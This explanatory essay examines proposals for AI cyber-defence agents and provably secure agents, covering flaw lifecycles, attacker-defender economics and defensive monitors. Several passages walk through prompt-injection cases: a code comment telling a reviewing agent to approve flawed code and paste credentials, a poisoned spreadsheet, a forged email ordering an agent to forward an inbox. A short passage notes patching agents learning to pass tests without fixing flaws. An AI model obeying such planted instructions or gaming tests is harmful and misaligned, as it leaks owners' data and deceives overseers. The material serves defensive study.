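# The case for AI cyber-defence agents and for provably secure agents, and the obstacles to each

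## The two proposals and the ideas they rest on

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let a stranger make a computer do what its owner forbids. Finding and repairing vulnerabilities has long been slow, skilled work. Now that language models can read and write code, researchers and public institutions have made two proposals. The first is for software makers and the people who run computer systems to use AI agents to find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers use them. An agent, here, is a language model that ordinary software connects to tools, so that it can run programs, edit files or send messages as well as produce text. Because attackers can deceive agents, the second proposal is for engineers to design them so that a mathematical proof, and not only passed tests, supports the claim that a given attack must fail.

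Both proposals appear in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025), a survey first posted in April 2025. It reviews what AI could then do for attackers and defenders and ends with a list of recommendations. To understand those recommendations, a reader needs to know how flaws arise and how they are removed.

### The life of a flaw

C is an older language that does not check where a program writes in memory. A programmer might set aside 64 bytes, numbered 0 to 63, for a user's name and write a loop that copies the name one character at a time. The loop should run while the position is less than 64. If the programmer types "less than or equal to 64" instead, the loop writes one character too many whenever a name has 65 characters or more.

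This is an off-by-one error, one of the simplest memory-safety flaws. The extra character overwrites the next byte in memory. This is often harmless, but the byte may belong to a length, a permission or an address that the program relies on later, in which case whoever chooses the 65th character also chooses part of that value. Guo and colleagues cite an off-by-one error in SQLite3, a database engine that most phones and web browsers include. An AI system patched it in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran for programs that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help.

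The programmer's edit introduces the flaw. Ordinary tests pass because nobody put a 65-character name in the test data. A defensive agent could review the edit before the project accepts it. Finding a flaw before release costs a fraction of what responding to it afterwards does, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* (2026) by CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service. An agent could also translate the function into a memory-safe language such as Rust, which blocks the stray write.

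If nobody catches the error at that point, it may stay in the code for years. People usually find such errors by reading the source, by static analysis (using a program to examine code without running it) or by fuzzing (feeding the software many semi-random inputs until it misbehaves). A language model can read the source too. It can also help the fuzzer, for instance by working out the input format the software expects, so that test inputs pass the first validity check and reach the copying loop.

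Suspecting a flaw is of little use until the finder has a proof of concept, an input that triggers it. In this example, a name of *n* characters makes the loop write to every position from 0 up to *n* − 1 or 64, whichever is smaller. The write leaves the reserved memory when the position exceeds 63, so any *n* ≥ 65 triggers the flaw. In real programs, an input must satisfy many such conditions to reach the flaw. Symbolic execution collects those conditions as formulas and hands them to a solver, and Guo and colleagues describe research in which a language model translates the conditions into the solver's notation. An input that only crashes the program is not yet an exploit, which uses the flaw to gain an effect such as reading a password.

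Next the report goes to a maintainer, one of the people who run the project and decide which changes to accept. The maintainer triages the report, which means working out whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether someone has already reported it. An agent can help by rerunning the proof of concept, tracing the crash back to the faulty comparison and searching old reports for duplicates. But it can also add to the maintainer's work. CERT-EU warns that models sometimes hallucinate vulnerabilities or misjudge their severity, so somebody has to check their output.

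People who find security flaws normally report them in private. KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026) describes how "white hat" hackers tell the developers first and sometimes receive a cash reward, called a "bug bounty", or public credit in return. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder withholds the details for a set time while the maintainers prepare a patch. An agent can draft the report, but CERT-EU advises keeping a human involved in the decision to disclose.

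The patch for the copying loop deletes one character, the equals sign. Most patches are harder, and a careless one can break a feature or leave a second route to the same flaw. Guo and colleagues recommend that patching agents check their work by differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and looks for differences. For this flaw, the two versions should behave the same on every name of up to 64 characters. CERT-EU has built a set of agents that generate a patch for each flaw they confirm, put it on a separate branch of the code and can open a request for the maintainers to merge it.

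Releasing a patch helps attackers as well as users, because anyone can compare the patched version with the old one, see what changed and work out the flaw. Security analysts therefore track the time to exploit, the interval between a patch's release and the first known attack. According to Google figures quoted by CERT-EU, the mean was 63 days in 2018 and had fallen to an estimated minus seven days by the 2026 edition of the same report, meaning that the first known attack came a week before the patch on average. A flaw that the software's makers have not yet patched, or do not yet know about, is called a zero-day.

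Finally, a patch protects nothing until someone installs it. CERT-EU reports that large organisations typically take 30 to 60 days, because a careful owner tests the update, introduces it in stages and plans how to undo it. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospitals. Agents could write the tests and resolve conflicts with other software. They could also add a temporary defence while the owner waits, such as a firewall rule that rejects names longer than 64 characters. In 2025 Guo and colleagues found no research specifically on AI help with this step.

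An attacker may strike before defenders' AI finishes hardening their systems. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), therefore proposes that defenders also use AI to detect and investigate threats and to automate the response.

### Agents and the text they read

A language model alone turns text into more text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a loop of ordinary code. The code sends the model instructions and a task. The model might reply with a request to open a file. The code then opens the file, adds its contents to the text so far and calls the model again. Guo and colleagues also call this arrangement a "hybrid system" because it joins a learned model to conventional software.

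That growing text is the weakness, because the owner's instructions and the file's contents reach the model in one stream, and nothing inside the model reliably keeps them apart. An attacker who can write part of the file can include text that looks like an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists attackers' possible aims, including unauthorised use of the agent's tools, theft of protected data and manipulation of the agent's conclusions. Researchers at the security company Invariant Labs tried the attack on working products. They planted an injection in a spreadsheet, ran the agents and then collected a document's contents from their own server. The providers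 fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

Suppose a software project uses an agent to review proposed changes. The agent can read files, run the project's tests, post comments and approve changes. An attacker submits the copying loop with its off-by-one error. In a code comment above the loop, the attacker writes that the security team has already checked this function, and that automated reviewers should approve it and paste the credentials file into their review so that the build can continue. The compiler ignores comments, and a human reviewer would probably find this one odd. But the model receives it in the same input as its real instructions, and if it complies, the flaw enters the project and a password becomes public.

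The example shows why the two proposals belong together. A defensive agent routinely reads material that attackers write, such as proposed code, bug reports, logs and malware samples. It may also hold things that attackers want, such as permission to change code and a list of unpatched flaws. Asking a person to confirm each sensitive action helps less than one might expect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a software-engineering agent that outside code has hijacked. The agent can add a line that imports a malicious package and leave the user to install it when the program fails to compile, so it does not need to attempt a download that the user might refuse.

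Securing agents also depends on cyber defence, because an agent's conventional code has vulnerabilities that somebody must find and patch. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), an account of Google research, half of the flaws disclosed in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026 affected frameworks for building agents.

### What "provably secure" means

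Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions, or use a second model to screen the text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues class both as heuristics, which make attacks harder but guarantee nothing. A proof can provide a guarantee, but only of the exact statement proved. "Provably secure" is shorthand for the claim that a system has a stated property, against an attacker with stated powers, so long as stated assumptions hold. Without those details the phrase has no definite meaning, and two "secure" designs may offer quite different guarantees. According to *Formal Guide to AIOracles* (2026), proposals for restricting agents are currently hard to compare because they lack shared formal definitions like those of modern cryptography.

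One example is a reference monitor, an idea security engineers have known since the 1970s. It is ordinary code that sits between the agent and its tools and checks every action against a policy before the action happens. The code reviewer's policy could allow it only to read project files, run the tests and post comments, so it could not approve a change.

The proof is short. Let *A* be the set of allowed actions, and let the model request any sequence of actions *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ. The monitor passes *r*ᵢ to the tools only if *r*ᵢ belongs to *A*, so every action that the tools carry out at the agent's request belongs to *A*. Approval does not belong to *A*, so no request from the agent results in an approval. This argument does not depend on how the model works, so it holds even if an attacker dictates the model's entire output.

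The security guarantee depends mostly on its assumptions. Every route to the tools must pass through the monitor, the attacker must be unable to alter the monitor or its policy, and each tool must do only what its description states. The last condition fails easily because a tool described as "run the tests" executes code that the attacker wrote in the proposed change. If that code can reach the project's server with the agent's credentials, it can approve the change without any request passing through the monitor.

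The property is also narrow. The agent can still post a comment that calls the copying loop safe, and if a tired maintainer believes it, the product will contain the flaw even though the theorem is still true.

Richer policies also consider what the agent has already done. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunovic, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2024) describes an analyser that checks the agent's current state against a set of rules before each action and raises an error if the action would break one. In the version that Invariant Labs describes, the analyser works on a trace, an ordered record of events such as user messages, the agent's replies and its tool calls. Rules over a trace can express conditions that a fixed list of actions cannot, such as "post no comment after opening the credentials file". That rule would have stopped the leak in the example even with commenting allowed.

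The guarantee in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) is conditional in the same way. If the monitor contains no language model, the tools it mediates cannot execute denied actions, and labelled channels cannot pass information where the policy forbids it. The guarantee does not cover tools outside the monitor or channels without labels.

### The recommendations of Guo, Potter and colleagues

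The survey analyses whether attackers or defenders stand to gain more from AI, then makes recommendations, two of which matter here. The first is to use AI in every phase of defence. For testing, Guo and colleagues want better agents for penetration testing, in which a hired team attacks a live system with the owner's consent, and models that can reason about whole code bases instead of single functions. For attack detection, they advise pairing AI with conventional methods wherever errors have serious consequences. For triage and patching, they propose groups of agents that use program-analysis tools and refine their answers based on the tools' feedback.

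Formal verification, which is on the same list, means proving, with a computer checking the steps, that a program meets an exact statement of what it must and must not do, called its specification. This takes a lot of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took tens of person-years, and later changes to the software can force engineers to rewrite the proofs. Much of the labour goes into finding invariants, which are facts that stay true every time a loop repeats. In the copying loop, a useful invariant is "the position is at most 63 at each write". A verifier will fail to prove this for the faulty version, which exposes the error. Language models can suggest candidate invariants, and they are well suited to this task despite being unreliable, because the solver rejects bad suggestions and so limits the damage.

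The other recommendation is to make hybrid systems themselves secure. Guo and colleagues call for design principles that apply familiar protections to agents, such as isolating privileges, controlling which tools an agent may use and confining it in a sandbox. They also want monitoring that raises an alarm in real time. Their long-term goal is provable security guarantees. One route they suggest is to verify the AI component and the ordinary code separately, with methods that suit each.

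In their survey, Guo and colleagues found no work on provable defences for hybrid systems as of 2025, and they gave two reasons. First, verification methods were developed for conventional programs, whose correct behaviour can be written down, whereas it is hard to state formally what a self-driving car's controller must do. Second, certified defences existed for neural networks but had not been extended to agents. The finding was somewhat too strong even then, since the analyser of Balunovic, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues already offered a formal guarantee about an agent's actions. It holds if "provable defence" means a proof that covers the model's own behaviour. Designs with proofs have appeared since, including the one by Costa, Köpf and colleagues in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. They mostly avoid having to prove how the model behaves by proving properties of the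 code around it.

Other organisations have taken up one proposal or the other. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) lists threat detection, vulnerability repair and software assurance among the opportunities for overstretched security teams. Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025), a roadmap the funder produced with RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks, sets out research tasks for securing agents. Song (2025), who co-wrote the survey, has since put more weight on proof, arguing in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* that patching cannot keep pace and that formally verified code is therefore essential.

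### AI cyber capability by December 2026

When the survey appeared, the best models could exploit flaws at roughly the level of a working practitioner and rarely solved expert problems, but they have since become more capable. CERT-EU reports that the best agents' success rate on CVE-Bench, a test that uses real critical vulnerabilities, rose from 13% to 90% in under a year. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine 181 times in several hundred attempts, while its predecessor had done so twice. The NCSC titled a December post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

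Defenders and attackers now both use these abilities outside the laboratory. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that large US technology firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it. In the same month, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were running teams of agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions into real systems.

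## Theoretical arguments about whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers and defenders now use the same kinds of model, so the case for defensive agents depends partly on which side gains more from those models. Guo and colleagues predicted that attackers would gain more in the short term and that the advantage might later pass to defenders. They had little field data in 2025, so they argued mainly from what each side has to achieve, how much a mistake harms it and how quickly it can act.

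### Abilities that serve both sides

A tool that finds a faulty copying loop for a maintainer will also find it for an intruder. Guo and colleagues use the term "equivalence classes" for defensive abilities whose development also helps attackers, and they list such abilities at every stage of defence.

| Stage of defence | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Penetration testing | Attacks tailored to one target |
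| Testing | Finding vulnerabilities | Finding vulnerabilities in the target |
| Detection | Recognising attacks with machine learning | Developing ways to evade recognition |
| Detection | Continuous monitoring of systems | Monitoring the defences |
| Triage | Proofs of concept and root-cause analysis | Locating and exploiting flaws |
| Triage | Reverse engineering, or working out how a compiled program functions | Understanding targets and stealing source code |
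| Repair | Generating patches and tests | Generating malware and exploits |
| Repair | Automated configuration | Automated installation and access |

The parallel between attack and defence is stronger in some rows than in others. Finding a flaw is the same task for attackers and defenders, but writing a patch that a maintainer will accept has little in common with writing malware, beyond the fact that both involve code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also raises the worry that tools for detecting vulnerabilities could help attackers as well as defenders, and it treats how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question.

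If a tool improves attack and defence equally, the result depends on what else each side has, so equivalence also does not show that attackers gain more. The maker of closed software has better information about it than an outsider. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information matters when agents look for unknown flaws in compiled Windows components. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reported 37% fewer distinct flaws without symbols, the names that help a reader follow compiled code, and 67% fewer without a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions. Microsoft also has the source code, so the same model should find more flaws for Microsoft than for an outsider. Open-source projects lack this advantage because attackers can read their code too.

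### Why attackers can use unreliable tools sooner

The stronger part of the argument is that failure does more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success. For a defender, a false alarm can interrupt legitimate work, a missed attack can let an intruder in, and a bad patch can break the product. Defenders therefore have to check an AI system's output before they rely on it, which takes time and usually people.

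An attacker needs to succeed only once to get into a system, but most attacks then have further stages, and the intruder has to get through all of them without setting off an alarm. An intruder with a 70% chance of success at each of six stages would complete the attack only about 12% of the time. Guo and colleagues accept that large organisations can build such layered defences, and that protections such as memory safety limit what an attacker can do with any one flaw, but they expect these measures to take a long time to spread.

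Installing patches is slow and laborious even when the patch is right, and some old systems never receive one. Until then, attackers can strike any unpatched machine. AI has also made it easier to waste defenders' time. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a language model can write a plausible but wrong security report in seconds, and an expert may need hours or days to reject it. The paper also cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in the patches they submit to a project. Such an attack costs about a thousandth of what the defence costs, and automated defences detect only around 62% of the attempts.

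Attackers want automation to give them scale, while defenders need it to be reliable. A tool that fails against most machines is still useful to an attacker who can try it on a million of them, but a hospital cannot easily hand control to a malware detector if nobody can explain its verdicts or predict when it will be wrong.

### The economic model

In an appendix, Guo and colleagues put the argument into a small model. Let *V* be the value of the object under attack, *C_A* the cost of the attack and *C_D* the cost of the defence. Let *p*(*C_A*, *C_D*), or *p* for short, be the probability that the attack succeeds. A successful attack transfers all of *V* from defender to attacker. The expected payoffs are then:

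- attacker: *pV* − *C_A*
- defender: −*pV* − *C_D*

An attack is worth making when its payoff is positive, which means *p* > *C_A*/*V*. Guo and colleagues assume that an undefended object is certain to be lost, which gives the defender a payoff of −*V*. Defence is then worthwhile when −*pV* − *C_D* > −*V*, or *p* < 1 − *C_D*/*V*.

For example, if an attack succeeds on 0.5% of targets and earns 5,000 dollars each time, an attempt is worth 25 dollars on average. If each attempt costs 1,000 dollars in skilled labour, the attacker loses 975 dollars per attempt and would need a 20% success rate to break even. If an agent cuts the cost to 10 dollars, the attacker gains 15 dollars per attempt and needs only a 0.2% success rate to break even. Over 10,000 targets, a loss of 9.75 million dollars becomes a profit of 150,000 dollars, even though the attack succeeds no more often than before.

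This part of the model is convincing because it depends only on a fall in cost. It also explains why small organisations, which were once not worth a skilled attacker's time, might become targets.

The defender's half of the argument is weaker, because it assumes that an undefended owner is certain to lose, which is far too pessimistic for a single attempt. In the example, such an owner loses 25 dollars per attempt on average, not 5,000. Under a better rule, defence pays when (*p*₀ − *p*)*V* > *C_D*, where *p*₀ and *p* are the probabilities of a successful attack without and with defence. Perfect protection is then worth 25 dollars against one attempt but nearly 5,000 against 1,000 attempts, since at least one of them would almost certainly succeed without it. Cheap attacks can therefore make defence more worthwhile, provided that it withstands repeated attempts. Guo and colleagues also note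 that victims often lose more than thieves gain, which strengthens the case for spending on defence.

Guo and colleagues base their prediction that attackers will gain on how *p* responds to each side's spending. The slope ∂*p*/∂*C_A* is the change in *p* when the attacker spends a little more, and ∂*p*/∂*C_D* is the change when the defender does. They think the attacker's slope will probably be steeper in the early stage, in which case *p* goes up if both sides spend an extra dollar. If *p* rises above 1 − *C_D*/*V*, defence stops paying for itself and poorer defenders may give up some of their protection.

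Nothing in the model shows that the attacker's slope is steeper. Guo and colleagues describe *p* as directly proportional to *C_A* and inversely proportional to *C_D*. Taken literally, that means *p* = *kC_A*/*C_D* for a constant *k*, as long as the result stays below 1. The slopes then have sizes *k*/*C_D* and *kC_A*/*C_D*², so the attacker's is steeper whenever the defender is already spending more than the attacker. That condition does not involve AI. A better attack tool raises *k*, which steepens both slopes by the same proportion, and if both sides double their spending, *p* does not change. Guo and colleagues may have meant only that *p* rises with one cost and falls with the other. In that case, the model does not determine which slope is steeper, and it would have to be measured.

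### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Guo and colleagues hypothesise that defenders could outspend attackers on searching for flaws and still miss the ones attackers find, because AI output is partly random and the two sides may discover different flaws in the same software.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which attackers find 20 and defenders find 80. If the discoveries are independent, defenders also find 16 of the attackers' 20, leaving attackers with 4 that defenders missed. In general, attackers have 20 × (1 − *q*) such flaws, where *q* is the share of the attackers' 20 that defenders also find.

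| Relation between the two sets of discoveries | *q* | Flaws that only attackers hold |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders found everything attackers found | 1 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.8 | 4 |
| Attackers found exactly what defenders missed | 0 | 20 |

The defenders put in the same effort in each row, but the number of flaws attackers can use ranges from zero to 20. Even the zero is correct only if users have installed the patches.

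*HoF-Bench* (2026) gives some idea of how much AI searches differ. It tested whether ten models could rediscover 95 flaws that AI had found before. One pass recovered on average 68% of what the same model found over four passes, so a defender who scans once leaves flaws that an attacker could find by running the same model again. Using different models helped only slightly more than repeating the scan with one. One pass from each of the four leading models would find an expected 68 flaws, compared with 65 for four passes of the strongest model. The ten models' forty passes together found 84. A defender can also make forty passes, so random variation is mainly a problem for those who stop after a few.

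The divergence was larger in the Windows tests. Kim and colleagues counted 110 cases in which a model found a previously unknown flaw. In 77 of them, another model had inspected the same function by the same point in its run and never reported a distinct flaw there. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) ran a much smaller test, in which three models looked for six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. One model found three, another found one, and the third found none.

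Linux maintainers have the opposite experience. A developer posting as wtarreau wrote in *Significant raise of reports* (2026) that duplicate reports on the kernel's security list had gone from unheard of to daily. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained in May that researchers with similar AI tools kept reporting the same flaws (Security Boulevard, *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow*, 2026). However, a contributor to Openwall's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) had sent about a dozen reports to one major project without anyone calling them duplicates.

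These observations are compatible, because a large group will produce some duplicate finds even when any two members rarely find the same flaw. Suppose 50 people each find 2 of a program's 1,000 flaws at random. Any two of them have only a 0.4% chance of sharing a find, but there are 1,225 pairs, so we should expect about five shared finds. Daily duplicates on a busy list are therefore weak evidence about *q* for one attacker and one defender. The list also includes only people who report what they find.

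Overlap also causes problems for coordinated disclosure, which relies on nobody else finding the flaw while the maintainers prepare a patch. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes a case in which someone else found a flaw that gives ordinary users full control of a Linux machine, and the details came out early.

### Checking an exploit and checking a patch

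Someone can check a proof of concept for the copying loop by running the program on a 65-character name and watching it crash. One run is enough, because it only has to show that a harmful input exists. A patch has to work for all inputs, so that no name causes the stray write and every legitimate name still works as before. Tests can check only some of those inputs. For example, a patch that rejected every name would pass the 65-character test but make the program useless.

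This difference was large in an attack-and-defence contest between agents reported in *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025). Patching success fell from 54.3% to 23.9% when the service also had to stay available.

How easily results can be checked also matters for training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that practice networks, called cyber ranges, suit this method well because an exploit either triggers the flaw or does not. A developer can score huge numbers of attempts without asking a human. For patches, the developer has to reward something less exact, such as passing a set of tests, and the agent may learn to pass the tests without repairing the flaw. All else equal,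 one would expect training to improve exploit-writing faster than patching. Differential fuzzing narrows this gap in checking, and a computer-checked proof could close it, but only for whatever the specification covers.

Checking exploits also has limits. Kim and colleagues replay each reported crash on four fresh pairs of virtual machines, which settles whether the crash is real, but they still need a language model to judge whether the agent explained the cause correctly, whether the flaw is a duplicate and how serious it is. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* that a crash is not yet an exploit, and that even an exploit that works on a test machine may fail against a hardened target. In 2024 one broker was offering 5 to 7 million dollars for iPhone zero-days, but that price was for exclusive, working access, not for a crash.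 An attacker who has to remain unnoticed must also check that the exploit will set off no alarms, a problem much like the defender's.

### How defenders could gain in the long run

Guo and colleagues expect several of these disadvantages to fade, though each of the gains they describe depends on conditions. Defenders could receive new models first and move from hand-written patches to machine-written ones with automated checks. As they removed flaws, the remaining ones would become harder and more expensive to find, and formal verification could rule out some kinds of flaw altogether. Better law enforcement would make the consequences of getting caught more serious.

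Early access to a model helps defenders only if their head start is longer than the time they need to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes, and only if attackers have nothing as good in the meantime. Some head start was still possible in November 2026. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the leading closed models found 25 to 116 distinct flaws each, while three models whose weights anyone can download found 13 to 19 each. But a closed model that anyone can rent gives defenders no lead over attackers who get past its safeguards.

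For the shrinking stock of flaws, Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, set out conditions exactly. They write about attacks on AI systems, but the mathematics fits any list of flaws. Suppose there are *N* flaws and testing proceeds in rounds. Each remaining flaw has at least a probability *ε* of discovery in every round, defenders repair whatever they discover, and no later change undoes a repair. A given flaw then survives *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − *ε*)^*t*. Adding this up over all the flaws gives:

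probability that any flaw remains ≤ *N*(1 − *ε*)^*t*

The bound on the probability that any flaw remains undiscovered shrinks towards zero with each round, so defenders eventually find them all. If there are 100 flaws and defenders have a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 180 rounds are enough for 99% confidence that they have found every flaw.

The guarantee changes if the list keeps growing. Majumdar and Chavan give the example of an endless list from which defenders repair one flaw per round. Every flaw is eventually repaired, but some are always open, and an attacker needs only one. Real software is more like this second case, because programmers keep adding code. CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) describes a future in which AI writes custom programs on demand and users delete some of them afterwards. Years of work on one code base would then protect less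 of the software people run.

Defenders need far fewer rounds of testing when each repair removes a whole family of flaws. Majumdar and Chavan consider a tester who draws one attack at random in each round. With 100 attacks that each need a separate repair, their formula gives an average of about 519 rounds to cover them all. If the attacks fall into ten families of ten and one repair fixes a whole family, the average is about 29. This is perhaps the best theoretical argument for memory-safe languages and verified components, which can remove an entire class of mistakes at once. The argument still holds when programmers write new code under the same rules.

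Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) warn in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI may give attackers the advantage unless new forms of AI-assisted defence arise. They raise the possibility that organisations could write and install their own patches without the vendor's approval. This would shorten the wait for repairs, but it raises questions about correctness, compatibility and liability. They call their forecasts speculation.

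### The case for training agents to attack

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders should not wait for the balance to improve. They argue that a shortage of skilled people long limited tailored attacks to the most valuable targets, and that agents are ending that shortage. AI developers have responded by filtering training data, training models to refuse, screening outputs and restricting access. These measures don't stop an attacker who can run and retrain an open-weight model on their own hardware. Ordinary defensive tools find flaws but are poor at predicting which ones attackers will use and how, which an agent can show by attacking a copy of the system.

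They make three proposals. First, researchers should build benchmarks that cover the whole course of an attack, including steps that current tests leave out, such as chaining exploits together. Second, developers should move from agents that follow an expert's fixed workflow to agents that learn through practice. Third, organisations should control the resulting agents by measuring each version's ability before deciding where it may run, confining the strongest agents to isolated and audited cyber ranges, and using the records of their attacks to train separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair. Only these defensive agents would be released to the public.

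Zhuo and colleagues discuss the objection that good attacking agents may be hard to train, because data on real attacks is scarce, most agents are unfamiliar with specialist tools, and new attacks differ from old ones. If the training succeeded, someone would also have to keep the agent in responsible hands. They concede that training a model to refuse may not be enough for this, and suggest adding access controls. The objection about difficulty has quickly become weaker. In tests by Kim and colleagues, seven general-purpose models found 146 previously unknown flaws in Windows components.

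Another objection is that criminals may not want unreliable agents. Zhuo and colleagues reply that phishing kits and exploit frameworks were also unreliable at first, but spread because they were cheap. Recent evidence makes that reply look stronger. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a real 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of agents against PaperCut, a print-management product, and compromised at least 440 systems. A further objection is that AI progress may stall. Zhuo and colleagues answer that existing models already strain defences and that planning for a stall would be reckless.

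A trained offensive agent is as useful to a thief as to its owner, so the plan to train one for defence depends on how well the cyber range and the model's weights are isolated. The plan's benefit also depends on what defenders lack. An agent that shows which flaws matter most can help a team with too many reports, but one that only finds more flaws will lengthen that team's backlog.

### Finding, fixing and the race between them

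Pesoli and colleagues put that backlog at the centre of their analysis, and they are more hopeful about defenders than Guo and colleagues are. All three have ties to security companies. They expect AI to make reading code, reproducing flaws and drafting fixes much cheaper, so that defence becomes a matter of how many repairs an organisation can get through. Their formula for the cost of one accepted fix is:

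(*C_G* + *C_V* + *C_R* + *C_T*) / (*N_c* × *π_s*)

*C_G* is the cost of generating candidate reports, *C_V* of validating them, *C_R* of preparing fixes and *C_T* of reviewing and shipping them. *N_c* is the number of candidates and *π_s* the fraction that are genuine vulnerabilities.

Suppose 1,000 candidate bugs cost 10,000 dollars to generate and 100,000 to validate, and 100 of them are genuine. Preparing the fixes costs 50,000 dollars, and reviewing and shipping them costs 30,000. Each accepted fix then costs 1,900 dollars. Free generation would reduce that only to 1,800, while halving the cost of validation would reduce it to 1,400. With numbers like these, improving validation is a better investment than improving bug-finding.

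Pesoli and colleagues add that attackers have other ways in, such as stolen passwords, so cheaper bug-finding need not produce a matching rise in successful attacks. However, their formulas cover only defenders' costs, so they can show that AI makes defenders more productive than before, but not whether attackers are improving faster.

Cosandal and colleagues model attackers and defenders together. In their model, new flaws keep appearing, defenders discover each one at a rate *d*, and it then waits in a queue for a patch. The spare patching capacity, *s*, is the rate at which defenders can finish patches minus the rate at which flaws appear. Until a flaw is patched, the attackers working on it attract others, and their number grows at a net rate *g*. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if *g* is smaller than both *d* and *s*. This is because the number of attackers grows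 like e^(*gt*), while the chance that a flaw is still open at time *t* eventually falls at the smaller of the rates *d* and *s*. If *g* is at least as large as that smaller rate, a few long-lived flaws attract so many exploits that the average is infinite.

In their baseline, *g* is 0.15, *d* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.20, and each flaw suffers 34 exploits on average. They then assume AI doubles the rates at which attackers gather and defenders discover and patch flaws. The rates at which new flaws appear and each attacker finishes and leaves stay the same. Now *g* is 0.55, *s* is 1.20 and *d* is only 0.50, so the average number of exploits per flaw becomes unlimited, even though both sides improved equally.

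However, a small change in one assumed number makes AI good for defenders. If the baseline discovery rate is 0.30 instead of 0.25, the same formula gives about 26 exploits per flaw before the doubling and about 13 after it. The unlimited average also depends on attackers' interest growing without end. Cosandal and colleagues analyse a second version in which that interest fades and the average stays finite. Their simulations confirm the algebra, but they chose the rates as examples and did not measure them.

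Majumdar and Chavan reach a different answer by modelling attackers who decide whether a search is worth the effort. Attackers give up when the defender's discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate reaches *vr*/*c*, where *v* is the attacker's gain for each unit of time an exploit stays usable, *r* is how quickly a unit of effort finds one, and *c* is the cost of that effort. If AI doubles *r* and both defensive rates, the threshold doubles while the product of the defensive rates quadruples, so deterrence gets easier. If AI also halves *c*, the threshold quadruples too, and deterrence is as hard as it was before. Full deterrence may still cost a defender more than the losses it would prevent.

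None of these models can show who gains until someone measures the quantities in them. Defenders' discovery and patching rates are the easiest to measure because organisations record the dates, and Cosandal and colleagues cite earlier work that estimates patching capacity from such records. The attackers' growth rate and the overlap *q* are much harder to observe, since defenders usually learn which vulnerabilities attackers hold only after the attackers use them. Guo and colleagues don't specify how long the "short term" in their prediction lasts, because their economic model does not include time. A single average would also hide large differences between organisations. The same model could give opposite results for a cloud company that patches within hours and a hospital that takes more than a year.

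## Agent designs that stop untrusted text from choosing actions

All of these calculations assume that a defender's agents keep working for the defender, but prompt injection can turn an agent against its owner. Training models to ignore injected instructions helps, and current models resist the obvious ones. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that this cannot be enough, because even if a defence stops 99% of attacks, attackers will look for the 1% that gets through. Filtering out suspicious text is also getting harder. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering rather than crude commands to override earlier instructions.

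The alternative is to assume that some injections will succeed and to build the rest of the system so that they do little harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle that once an agent has read text an attacker could have written, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the rule of thumb that an attacker whose injection succeeds can make the agent do anything it could do at a user's request.

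### A task with a hostile email

Suppose a user tells an office agent, "Send the quarterly report to the address in Bob's email." The agent can read mail, open files and send messages. An attacker has forged the email from Bob, and the mail server has not detected the forgery. The email gives the attacker's address and contains an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox there. An ordinary agent adds the email to the model's input. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker receives both the report and the inbox.

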